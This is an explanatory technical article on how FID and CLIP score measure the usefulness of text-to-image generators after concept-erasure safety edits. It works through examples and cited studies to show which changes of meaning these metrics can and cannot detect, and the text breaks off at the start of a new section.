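# What FID and CLIP score show, and miss, about image generators after safety edits

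## What is a safety edit, and how is an edited image generator's usefulness usually checked?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022 and updated several times since, is the best-known open example, and much of the research in this field uses it. Text-to-image models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures from the web, so they also learn to produce nudity, violence, protected characters and the styles of particular artists.

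Developers who do not want to offer this material can put filters around the model. Stable Diffusion, for example, has a checker that compares each finished picture with 17 explicit concepts and returns a black image if the match is too close. Developers can also make a safety edit, which is a change to the trained image generator itself, in its weights or at generation time, meant to stop it from producing some kind of content. Researchers mostly call this "concept erasure". The content to be removed is the target concept, and the generator is called the original model before the edit and the edited model after it.

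A safety edit can fail in two ways. The removed concept may come back, often because someone has searched for a prompt that brings it back, and many papers study such attacks. The edit may also damage the images the model produces for benign prompts, which are requests unrelated to the removed content. The edited model's utility is how well it still handles benign prompts.

### From prompt to picture

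*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes Stable Diffusion as three networks working together. The text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Phrases with related meanings get similar embeddings, and the words around a term affect the result. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similarity of 0.61 between "birthday suit" and "nude", but only 0.13 between "formal suit" and "nude".

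The denoising network generates the picture. It is trained on pictures with random noise mixed in and learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, typically over about 50 steps. At every step, the network receives the prompt's embedding through its cross-attention layers, which is how the text shapes the picture. All this happens in a compressed version of the image, which the remaining network, the decoder, expands to full size at the end. A number called the random seed fixes the starting noise, so the same model, settings, prompt and seed produce the same picture.

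One more ingredient matters for safety edits. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the system exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + α × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

This is called classifier-free guidance. The guidance scale α is greater than 1, commonly 7.5, and a larger value makes the image follow the text more closely.

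### Where safety edits act, and what else they touch

Kim and Qi sort the methods mainly by whether developers train the model further, solve directly for new weights, or intervene during image generation. For side effects, it is more useful to sort them by which part of the generator the edit affects.

Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder, CLIP, on matched sets of safe and unsafe texts and images, so that an unsafe prompt gets the embedding of a harmless one and the denoising network never receives the unsafe request. But every prompt passes through the same encoder, so retraining shifts benign embeddings too. Methods of this type usually include a penalty that keeps each benign prompt's embedding near its original position. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a penalty treats prompts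 one at a time and doesn't preserve the distances between them. In the paper's illustration, the original encoder places "Three dogs" closest to "Three golden retrievers", "Two golden retrievers" a little further off, and a cat far away. Many small, separate shifts can crowd these prompts together or reorder them, which leaves the denoising network with less information to distinguish two dogs from three.

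Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, trains the denoising network further so that its noise prediction for the target ("Van Gogh", say) matches its prediction for a neutral stand-in such as "artist". The weights that draw a Van Gogh also help to draw other things, so the edit can harm those too, especially ones that resemble the target. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes experiments that removed one object at a time and then tested the others. The harm was mostly to related concepts, and removing A could hurt B more than removing B hurt A. In every edited model that *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) covers, removing "cup" cut accuracy for "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50%. According to *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), edits that destroy the model's knowledge of the target tend to hurt related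 concepts more than edits that steer the drawing process around it.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a term to the guidance that pushes the picture away from a list of unwanted concepts as it forms. Qiu and colleagues found that SLD and the simpler "negative prompt" method altered the picture even when the prompt was benign. Their own method, the Embedding Sanitizer, sits between the text encoder and the denoising network, scores each word fragment for harmfulness and subtracts the harmful part. Raising its strength setting also slightly changed the layout of benign pictures. Safety edits therefore have side effects wherever they are made, and what matters in practice is how large those effects are.

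### Three things people mean by utility

Saying that an edited model "still works" can mean that its pictures look good, with no smears or broken anatomy, that they show what the prompt asks for, or that they match what the original model would have produced. Qiu and colleagues distinguish the first two as fidelity and specificity. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) uses the third, counting it as a success that the edited model's pictures stay close to the original's in contours, textures and background.

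A safety edit can change what a generator draws without reducing image quality. Suppose a developer removes nudity from a generator, and afterwards the model draws a temple where it used to draw a church. The temple is handsome and sharply drawn, so image quality has not suffered. The loss of the church is a side effect in this invented example, but when churches appear in this research, they are usually the target. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for instance, includes "Church" among the objects it removes on purpose.

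If the prompt was "a church on a hill" and the edited model draws a temple, it has failed, because the picture matches neither the prompt nor what the original model would have drawn. If the prompt was only "a place of worship", the temple is a correct answer, but the edit has still changed the model's behaviour. If the same thing happens with seed after seed, the model has a new tendency in how it depicts religion, which nobody chose. Suppose instead that the prompt was "a temple by a lake", and the edited model draws a temple with a different roof and different trees from the original model's. The picture is good and correct. Only someone who demands an identical image would object, and a change of seed would have altered the original model's picture just as much.

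A measure of utility should respond to the church on the hill but change little for the two temples. Whether it should respond to the place of worship depends on what the developer promised to preserve.

### The COCO check

In practice most developers do something simpler. They take prompts from the captions in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with short human-written descriptions, and have the edited model generate one picture per prompt. Then they compute two numbers over the whole batch. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images, and a lower FID means the sets are more alike. The CLIP score is the average similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each prompt and its picture, and a higher score means a better match. Kim and Qi describe this combination as the common way to establish that an edit has not harmed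 the rest of the model, with FID used to measure image quality and the CLIP score used to measure agreement with the text.

The batch usually holds between 3,000 and 30,000 pictures. Qiu and colleagues used 5,000, Yousaf and colleagues used 10,000, and Sun and colleagues used 30,000 for one part of their study and 10,000 for the rest. Studies also differ in which images they compare the batch against when calculating FID. Qiu and colleagues used real COCO photographs, so their FID measures how photographic the output is. *GRACE* (2026) and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) use images from the original model, so their FID measures how close the edited model's output is to the original's.

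Scores from different papers are hardly comparable. For the same unedited model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Qiu and colleagues report an FID of 25.15, Yousaf and colleagues 17.23, and Sun and colleagues 35.02. Their CLIP scores are 31.31, 26.5 and 31.08, respectively. These gaps are far larger than most of the before-and-after differences that developers report. The number of images, the reference set, the generation settings and the version of CLIP can all change the scores. An edited model's score is therefore informative only when compared with the original model's score from the same run.

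In July 2026, Yousaf and colleagues tabulated how 12 safety methods had been tested for usefulness. Eleven report FID and eleven report a CLIP score, so at least ten report both. Nine use COCO. The exceptions are STEREO, tested on prompts from a collection of unsafe requests, SalUn, tested on object classes it was meant to preserve, and SafeR-CLIP, tested on a separate prompt collection called Parti-Prompts. Only SLD's entry mentions a study with human judges. Yousaf and colleagues chose the 12 methods to support a case against the two metrics, and their table has no column for other kinds of test. The table is good evidence that FID and the CLIP score are nearly universal, but weaker evidence that developers look at nothing else.

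Papers from the second half of 2026 still check usefulness with FID and CLIP score, or with CLIP score alone. *HyperErase* (2026), which covers the removal of 14 concepts, uses CLIP score to measure agreement with the text and FID to measure image quality. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports one FID (17.14) and one CLIP score (30.49) for the full set of 30,000 COCO prompts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests general ability only with a CLIP score on 200 COCO captions.

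Researchers have also used this check on generators built quite differently from the early Stable Diffusion models. Sun and colleagues applied it to FLUX.1 Schnell, which has a newer type of network and a second text encoder. *SACE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Infinity-8B, which builds pictures from discrete tokens, from coarse to fine, and is not a diffusion model.

Some papers depart from the usual FID and CLIP score checks. *GRACE* reports separate FID figures for benign prompts, near neighbours of the target and the broader category. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) replaces FID with CMMD, a different distance between sets of images, and compares the edited model's pictures with the original's over 5,000 COCO captions. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) pairs the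 CLIP score with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person. Several papers, including *HyperErase*, also run a classifier on objects or styles that should survive the edit. Most of these changes improve the comparison with the original model, but none checks whether each thing named in a prompt appears in the picture.

### How developers read the two numbers

The table gives the scores before and after an edit in three of these studies. The row for Yang and colleagues shows results for their nudity edit.

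| Study | Generator | COCO images | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5,000 | 25.15 → 24.56 | 31.31 → 31.00 |
| Sun and colleagues | FLUX.1 Schnell | 30,000 | 21.98 → 21.11 | 31.33 → 32.19 |
| Yang and colleagues | Infinity-8B | 30,000 | 25.3 → 23.5 | 31.6 → 31.3 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that their method has "a negligible impact on specificity and fidelity", though they grant that it slightly reduces the agreement between text and image. Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim about a similar edit that removed Van Gogh's style. They write that benign prompts are "perfectly preserved", although the CLIP score fell from 31.6 to 31.2 (31.3 in their table). FID fell in all three rows, which would usually be read as a slight improvement in the pictures. But removing nudity is unlikely to have made a model better at drawing street scenes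 and kitchens. The small drop in FID more plausibly means that the output shifted in some way that lowers the score without improving the pictures.

FID and CLIP score do reveal gross damage. When Qiu and colleagues trained their sanitizer without the term that protects benign prompts, the CLIP score dropped to 27.07 and FID rose to 29.10. The two metrics can also give conflicting results. In the same study, ESD had the best FID of all the methods (24.38) but the lowest CLIP score (29.25), which Qiu and colleagues interpret as good pictures that follow the prompt less well.

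A small change in the average score doesn't show that every picture changed only a little. A fall of 0.31 in the mean CLIP score could mean that every picture matches its caption very slightly less well. It could equally mean that 19 pictures in 20 keep their score and the twentieth loses 6.2 points, which is more than the drop Qiu and colleagues saw when they left out the protection for benign prompts. When Yang and colleagues removed "Church" from Infinity-8B, FID and CLIP score barely changed, going from 25.3 to 24.9 and from 31.6 to 31.5, but the accuracy that appears to measure the objects they meant to keep fell from 73.2% to 67.7%.

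## What does FID measure, and which changes of meaning can it not see?

FID compares two batches of pictures as wholes. It does not use the prompts or compare individual pictures with their counterparts in the other batch. This explains most of what FID can and cannot detect about a safety edit.

### From pictures to a distance

Every picture first passes through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort the roughly one million photographs in ImageNet into 1,000 classes. Just before it assigns a class, the network produces 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 cells, each recording how strongly one visual pattern appears in each part of the picture. Averaging over each grid gives 2,048 numbers, called the picture's features, but loses most of the information about where things are.

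The developer then summarises each batch by the mean m of every feature and by the covariance matrix S, a table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers that records how much each feature varies and which features tend to rise together. With m1 and S1 for one batch and m2 and S2 for the other,

FID = |m1 − m2|² + Tr(S1 + S2 − 2(S1 S2)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. In the second term, Tr (the trace) adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. This term is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal, and positive otherwise.

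With only one feature per picture, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Four pictures with the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Four pictures with the values 0, 0, 6 and 6 have mean 3 and standard deviation 3, so the FID between the two batches is (2 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 5. A third batch of eight pictures, one with the value 0, six with the value 2 and one with the value 4, has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, like the first batch. The FID between the first and third batches is therefore 0, even though they have no values in common.

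This happens because the formula gives the true distance between two distributions only if both are normal (bell-shaped). *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) applied three standard statistical tests to the Inception features of 30,000 COCO pictures, and all three firmly rejected normality. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows how misleading the score can then be. Starting from noise, Chen adjusted the pixels of 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their features came close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, which is lower, and so better, than the 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. Chen had to aim for this result, and a safety edit is unlikely to change many pictures and leave both the mean and covariance intact by accident, so this weakness matters less here than the ones below.

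### The right pictures for the wrong prompts

Suppose FID used only two features, one that is 1 for a church and 0 for a temple, and one that is 1 for a hill and 0 for a lake. The original model receives four prompts equally often: a church on a hill, a church by a lake, a temple on a hill and a temple by a lake. After the edit, it draws temples when asked for churches and churches when asked for temples, so every picture shows the wrong building. But the batch still contains the same four kinds of picture in the same proportions, so the mean and covariance of the features are unchanged and FID is 0.

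The cancellation depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the batch had contained only churches on hills and temples by lakes, in equal numbers. The same swap would produce temples on hills and churches by lakes. Each feature would keep its mean of 0.5 and its variance of 0.25, but the covariance between them would go from +0.25 to −0.25. The product S1 S2 would be zero, the trace term would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and FID would be 1. So FID can detect a change in what appears together within a picture, but it cannot detect which prompt a picture belongs to, because shuffling the pictures among the prompts leaves m and S unchanged.

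An edit is unlikely to swap churches and temples perfectly, but it could cause milder versions of the same problem. Yousaf and colleagues worry that an edit may crowd the prompts for two dogs and three dogs together. If the model then draws either number at random, half the pictures will have the wrong count, but the batch will still contain about as many pairs and trios as before.

### Small shares of a large batch

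More often, churches would turn into temples while temples stayed as they were. This shifts the mix of pictures, so FID can change. The size of that change depends on how much of the batch was altered.

Let a share p of the pictures change, and let their average features move by d. The mean of the whole batch then moves by p·d. If the reference set consists of the original model's own pictures, the mean term of FID is

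p²|d|²

If d has length 10, the mean term is 100 when every picture changes, 1 when p = 10%, and 0.01 when p = 1%.

The covariance term also adds little. If the features of the original pictures have a standard deviation of 5 along the direction of d, and the pictures that change were typical of the batch in that direction, then at p = 1% the variance rises from 25 to 25.99 and the standard deviation from 5 to about 5.098. This adds about 0.0096, which brings the total FID to about 0.02. In general the covariance term also shrinks with p², provided that the original covariance matrix is non-singular, meaning that the pictures' features vary at least somewhat in every direction. If they did not vary at all in some direction, new variation there would add to FID in proportion to p. A batch of 2,048 pictures or fewer always has such a direction, because so few points cannot vary in all 2,048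 dimensions.

Qiu and colleagues treated an FID change of 0.59 as negligible. Losing the churches in this example would change FID by about a thirtieth of that.

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains a real case that looks like dilution. Some of the edits it tests make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw one object in place of another, such as a smartphone for "telephone". These edits resemble the church and temple example, except that the substitution is intentional. FID went from 40.13 to 40.34, presumably because few prompts in the batch named the replaced objects.

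Dilution depends partly on the choice of batch. If every prompt asks for a church, p is 100% and the same edit produces a mean term of 100. *GRACE* takes a step in this direction by reporting separate FID figures. But the developer has to suspect beforehand that the edit affects churches, and a COCO batch is appealing because it doesn't require that suspicion.

### When the reference set is real photographs

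Many studies compare the edited model's pictures with COCO photographs. The original model already differs from the photographs, so let δ be the gap between its mean features and theirs. The edit changes the mean term from |δ|² to |δ + p·d|², a difference of

2p(δ·d) + p²|d|²

where δ·d is positive if the edit moves the pictures further away from the photographs and negative if it moves them closer. For small p the first part dominates. The response is now of order p instead of p², which sounds like an improvement, but it can have either sign. Keep the length of d at 10 and let δ have length 4. If 1% of the pictures change and d points straight away from the photographs, FID rises by 0.81. If d points straight towards them, FID falls by 0.79. If d is at right angles to δ, FID rises by only 0.01. Two unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions are usually close to a right angle, so the extreme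 values are unlikely, but nothing fixes the sign. The covariance term behaves in the same way.

An edit can therefore damage what the model generates and still lower its FID. For example, if the original model's churches look like postcards and the temples that replace them have the duller light of COCO snapshots, the replacement would bring the batch closer to the photographs.

FID falls fairly often after real edits. He et al. used Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which changes the attention weights directly, to remove a broad group of unsafe concepts, including violence and nudity, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID against COCO fell from 40.13 to 36.65, while the CLIP score fell from 31.17 to 31.06. Another UCE edit, meant to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of professions, lowered FID to 37.81. He et al. attribute this second fall to better visual fidelity, but a change in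 content or style that happened to make the pictures more like COCO would explain the numbers at least as well. They don't report how many pictures they used or how much the scores varied between runs, so part of each fall may be chance.

If the original model's pictures are the reference, any departure from them can only raise the distance, so the sign is no longer uncertain. However, the distance then scales with p², as in the previous calculation, so rare changes barely affect it.

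### What the features can tell apart

Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include church, mosque, monastery and stupa (a domed Buddhist shrine), so it had to learn features that separate these buildings. When FID does not register that a church has become a stupa, the change was present in the individual image's features but was lost when they were averaged over the batch.

Inception-v3 was not trained to recognize some finer changes. ImageNet has no general class for temples, and no classes that separate a Hindu temple from a Shinto shrine. The network may still respond differently to the two because their surfaces and outlines differ. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) argue that the 2,048 features correspond almost directly to the ImageNet classes, since only one linear step separates them from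 the class scores. The network can ignore anything that does not help it classify images. They add that classifiers of this kind rely mainly on texture and much less on shape.

To find out what FID responds to, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues added one generated picture at a time to a set of 49,999 and mapped which parts of it most influenced the score. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and in pictures of faces the influential regions mostly lay outside the face, on things like seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. In pictures of cats, for which ImageNet has several classes, the influence fell much more on the animal. An edit that made everyone in a crowd look older, or turned smiles into frowns, could therefore barely change FID even if it affected every picture. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which FID responded to only one of several prominent objects in a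 picture, so it may also miss changes in how well a generator follows prompts about counts and combinations.

Their next experiment shows how far the mix of classes alone can move the score. They kept the same generator and chose which of its pictures to include so that Inception-v3 assigned as many generated pictures as real ones to each class. FID fell by between 8.4% and 11.3% on five datasets. When they measured the same selections with CLIP features, the fall was at most 2.1%, so the pictures had hardly become better. FID fell by 8.7% after the UCE edit for unsafe content. The two experiments use different generators and datasets, but the comparison is a reason not to take a fall of that size as evidence of better pictures.

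Style affects FID much more. He and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on 1,220 pictures in the style of the *Naruto* comics, and FID rose by 74%, from 40.13 to 69.71. When they looked at the generated pictures, they found that the content was still right. FID rose because the pictures no longer looked like photographs, whereas deliberately replacing one object with another had changed it by 0.5%.

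### Batch size, resizing and the choice of photographs

Two batches of real photographs from the same collection score above the ideal FID of zero because a limited number of pictures never gives the exact mean and covariance, and the errors add up instead of cancelling. The covariance matrix alone has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. Chen compared disjoint sets of photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With 200 photographs in each set, FID was 121.0. With 2,000 it was 24.3, and with 25,000 it was still 1.99.

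This bias explains part of the disagreement between papers that use different numbers of pictures. Using the same number for the original and edited models helps, but it may not remove the bias, because Chong and Forsyth found that its size depends on the model being tested (cited in *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026). FID is also insensitive when computed on very small batches. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports an ImageNet comparison in which FID clearly separated synthetic from real pictures only above about 2,000 samples.

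Resizing and compression also affect FID. Inception-v3 takes images of a fixed, fairly small size, so most generated images must be shrunk first, and different programs shrink them differently. Xu and colleagues cite experiments by Parmar, Zhang and Zhu in which careless resizing and image compression changed the features and therefore the score.

The choice of reference photographs can determine whether FID improves or worsens. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and varied only the number of denoising steps, from 15 to 50. More steps generally gave better pictures according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. FID also improved when the reference was either of two collections of faces, but it worsened when the reference was COCO, Flickr30K or ImageNet. On these broad collections,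 FID followed the variety of the generated pictures more closely than their individual quality, and variety can shrink as each picture gets cleaner.

Lee and Pak attribute this to how tightly the reference photographs cluster in feature space. In their statistical model, that density accounts for 70.7% of the difference between datasets, but the model is based on only six datasets. Density also doesn't fully predict how FID behaves, since COCO is slightly denser than MJHQ-30K, yet FID behaved worse on COCO. The observation is better supported than the explanation. It complicates the evaluation of safety edits because COCO is the usual reference, and a lower FID there may accompany pictures that are more varied but individually worse.

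### Where FID is dependable

FID responds well when a generator loses a large part of its range. Chen removed two of the ten classes from sets of CIFAR-10 pictures and checked how often different measures could detect the loss from only 200 pictures per set. A test based on FID detected it in 93% of the trials, more often than any other measure compared. It also had the highest rate, 94%, when half the classes of a larger collection were missing. These removals changed 20% and 50% of the material. By the p² rule, a change in 1% of the material produces a mean term 400 times smaller than the same change in 20%.

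Whether FID detects a loss of variety within classes depends on how severe the loss is. When Chen restricted a face generator to more and more typical faces, with 5,000 pictures per set, FID rose steadily from 5.97 to 57.89. But when he pulled the features only 5% closer to their average, the FID test detected the change in 8% of trials, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows. FID is therefore a reasonable way to detect a broken model, one that draws noise, repeats itself or has lost whole categories. If FID barely rises, the developer can rule out damage on that scale but little else.

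### Repairs

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) keeps the Inception features and replaces the formula. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares every picture with every other by means of a similarity function k, called a kernel:

MMD² = average k within batch 1 + average k within batch 2 − 2 × average k between the batches

If the two batches come from the same distribution, pictures are on average as similar across the batches as within them, and the expected result is zero. The usual estimate leaves out the comparison of each picture with itself, which removes the bias from small batches. KID's kernel is a polynomial of degree three, so it compares somewhat more than mean and covariance, but two different distributions can still match on everything it measures. Chen's noise images scored near zero on KID, as real photographs did.

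CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed, replaces both the features and the distance used in FID. Its features come from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures of every kind, and its distance uses the kernel exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), with σ = 10. With this kernel, the distance between two distributions of embeddings is zero only if they are identical. In one test, human raters compared pictures from the full version of the generator Muse with pictures from a version that stopped refining them early, and preferred the full version in 92.5% of cases. FID, where lower is better, gave the early-stopped version 18.42 and the full version 21.40. KID also ranked the early-stopped version higher, while CMMD ranked the full version higher. The test covers only one generator and one kind of damage, chosen by the people who designed CMMD, but FID is supposed to detect this kind of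 visible loss of quality.

Other researchers keep a standard distance and change only the network. Xu and colleagues describe a recommendation to use DINOv2, which learns from pictures without class labels, and they offer their own network for judging texture. Their comparison of twelve generators shows how much the choice of network matters. The generator RAR-XXL had an FID of 1.482, slightly lower than the 1.491 of a separate set of real photographs, but it was second to last on CMMD, at 7.241 against 0.048 for the photographs. Lee and Pak found, however, that scores still depended on the reference set with DINOv2 features and with KID. *M3-Score* (2026), which deals with generated medical scans, notes that CLIP lacks the knowledge to judge anatomy.

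ZID, the measure that Chen proposes, combines six statistics and calibrates the result by shuffling. It repeatedly mixes the two batches, divides them at random and recalculates the score to find how large a score chance alone would produce. ZID also indicates whether the new batch is more or less varied than the reference. It gave the noise images a score of 17.2, against 0.86 for real photographs, and detected the 5% loss of variety in 97% of trials. The shuffling is the most useful part for safety edits, because a 0.6 change in FID doesn't by itself show whether the batches differ by more than chance, and shuffling can test that. But it tests only whether the batches differ, and with enough pictures almost any edit, including a harmless one, will produce a detectable difference.

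| Measure | Bias from small batches | Different batches with equal mean and covariance | Features tied to ImageNet classes | Dilution of rare changes | Prompts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KID | removed | partly removed | remains | remains | remains |
| CMMD | removed | removed | removed, with CLIP's own gaps instead | remains | remains |
| FID with DINOv2 features | remains | remains | removed | remains | remains |
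| ZID | allowed for by shuffling | removed | depends on the features used | remains | remains |

For KID and CMMD, the dilution can be calculated exactly. If a share p of the pictures changes, the squared distance from the original batch is p² times the squared distance between the old and new versions of those pictures. The kernel limits CMMD to 2,000 on its usual scale, so changing 1% of the pictures can move it by at most 0.2, and it reaches that maximum only if the old and new pictures have nothing in common.

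Coverage measures dilute the loss of a rare subject less than FID does. *CADMA* (2026) matches reference pictures one-to-one with generated pictures that have similar features, and reports the share of reference pictures matched. If 1% of the original model's pictures are churches and the edited model draws none, that share can drop by one percentage point. Whether it does depends on how far the program searches for a match. By default, it can search as far from each reference picture as that picture's 70th-nearest neighbour in the reference set. In a batch of 10,000 with 100 churches, a church's 70 nearest neighbours could all be churches, but in a batch of 3,000 with 30 churches, some must show other subjects, so a generated temple may be close enough to match a church.

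None of these measures can detect the exchange of churches and temples, because each compares two sets of images and gives the same result regardless of which prompt produced which image. To detect it, the developer has to use the prompts, for instance by measuring the images for church prompts and temple prompts separately. The exchange then shows up fully in both results. KID and CMMD help most here because they can work with a few hundred images per set, while FID's value at that size is mostly bias.

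## What does the CLIP score measure, and which changes of meaning can it not see?

The CLIP score compares each picture with its own prompt, so it can detect the swap of churches and temples that FID misses. The swapped pictures don't match their prompts, so the average score falls. CLIP's training determines how far it falls and which other mismatches leave it unchanged.

### How CLIP learns to match

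CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length, and neither has access to the other's input. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks on pictures from the web and the texts that came with them. They had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people can describe the same picture in many ways. So they gave CLIP the easier task of picking which whole caption belongs to a picture.

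Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch the system computes the similarity s between every picture and every caption, over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each picture, the system then turns the similarities into probabilities:

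probability of the true caption = exp(s of the true caption / τ) ÷ sum of exp(s / τ) over all captions in the batch

Training raises this probability for every picture and the corresponding probability for every caption. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. CLIP learns τ during training, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) gives its final value as 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies every similarity by 100. Radford and colleagues capped this factor at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

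### From similarity to score

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this similarity into a grade for captions that computers write for photographs. With v for the picture's embedding and c for the text's,

CLIP score = w × max(cos(v, c), 0)

and the score of a batch is the average over its pairs. They set w to 2.5 because the cosines they observed ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, and this factor stretches them to fill the range from 0 to 1. They never observed a negative cosine, so the floor at zero hardly matters.

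Most safety papers multiply by 100 instead, as does the formula for image generators in *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024). The factor probably comes from CLIP's training, since *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) defines the score with the same scale that CLIP applies to its similarities. Some papers report the bare cosine. The same match can therefore appear as 0.30, 0.75 or 30, and *Faster Diffusion* (2023) explains that published scores near 0.75 and 0.3 differ only in this scaling. The figures below are bare cosines unless marked otherwise.

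The CLIP score leaves out parts of some pictures and prompts. The version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and divides them into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, which leaves little room for small details. *ContextRef* (2023) points out that CLIP models expect pictures cropped to the centre and that most of their text encoders stop after 77 word fragments. A church at the far edge of a wide picture, or in the last line of a very long prompt, may not affect the score.

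### Why a good match scores only about 0.3

The probabilities in training depend only on the differences between similarities, so raising every caption's similarity to a picture by the same amount would not change them. At a temperature of 0.01, a modest difference is enough to give the true caption a high probability. If all 32,767 wrong captions had the same similarity to the picture, the true caption's similarity would need to be 0.104 higher for a probability of 50%, and 0.15 higher for 99%. Beyond that, training does little to push a true pair's similarity closer to 1.

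Picture and text embeddings also lie in separate regions, a pattern that *Mind the Gap* (2022) named the modality gap. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that on COCO the average similarity is about 0.3 between two pictures or between two captions, but close to zero between a picture and a caption. By this measure, a picture and its own caption are about as similar as two pictures chosen at random.

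*Mind the Gap* traced the separation between picture and text embeddings partly to the two networks' random starting weights. Mager and colleagues tested this by giving two image networks the same starting weights and training them on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of embeddings coincided at first but separated almost immediately when the temperature was low. The training formula can evidently produce a gap without any difference between pictures and text, as *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also argues.

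The CLIP score has no natural top or bottom, but *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2024) provides some reference points. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored between 0.256 and 0.286 on prompts for three landmarks and three painters' styles. When the Eiffel Tower was removed with either of two editing methods, ESD and SPM, the model produced pictures for the Eiffel Tower prompt that Fuchi and Takagi call "completely unrelated", but it still scored 0.111 with ESD and 0.190 with SPM. The difference between the scores of a correct picture and an irrelevant one may therefore be 0.15 or less.

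The score also depends on the subject. The unedited model's images of the Tokyo Tower scored 0.283 and its images of the Eiffel Tower scored 0.256, even though Fuchi and Takagi noticed that the Tokyo Tower had the wrong shape. So a gap of about 0.03 between two subjects doesn't show that the model draws one of them better.

### What matching leaves unlearned

During training, CLIP can usually pick "a red car and a blue dog" out of a batch of 32,768 captions just by recognising a car and a dog. Which one is red matters only if the batch also contains a caption like "a blue car and a red dog", which is rare when captions are taken at random from the web. Similarly, recognising dogs and a beach is enough to pick "three dogs on a beach" unless the batch also contains a caption like "two dogs on a beach", so the number of dogs rarely matters either.

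Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates how little there is to gain from learning these distinctions. Lo considers a simplified form of training in which the true caption competes with one wrong caption at a time. If the true caption leads by m, the penalty is log(1 + exp(−m)). A model that cannot distinguish a caption from its swapped version has m = 0 and pays log 2, or about 0.69, whenever the two meet. If they meet in a share π of all comparisons, learning the right pairing can save at most about

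π × log 2

plus a term that becomes tiny when the model easily rejects all the other captions. With one such meeting in a million comparisons (an assumed figure), the saving is less than 0.000001 per comparison. Training does reward the right pairing, but almost any other improvement pays better. Even learning the pairings exactly backwards would cost little.

Researchers call the resulting behaviour "bag of words", because the model treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. A text encoder that ignored word order entirely would give "a red car and a blue dog" and its swapped version the same embedding, so any picture would score the same with both. Actual CLIP encoders separate the two slightly. Lo measured the separation in 18 text encoders, using 675 combinations of two objects and two colours, and found that it was 25% to 35% of what the geometry would allow. The encoders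 have room to separate such captions further, and the separation is small mainly because training does not reward a larger one.

### From Winoground to the newest encoders

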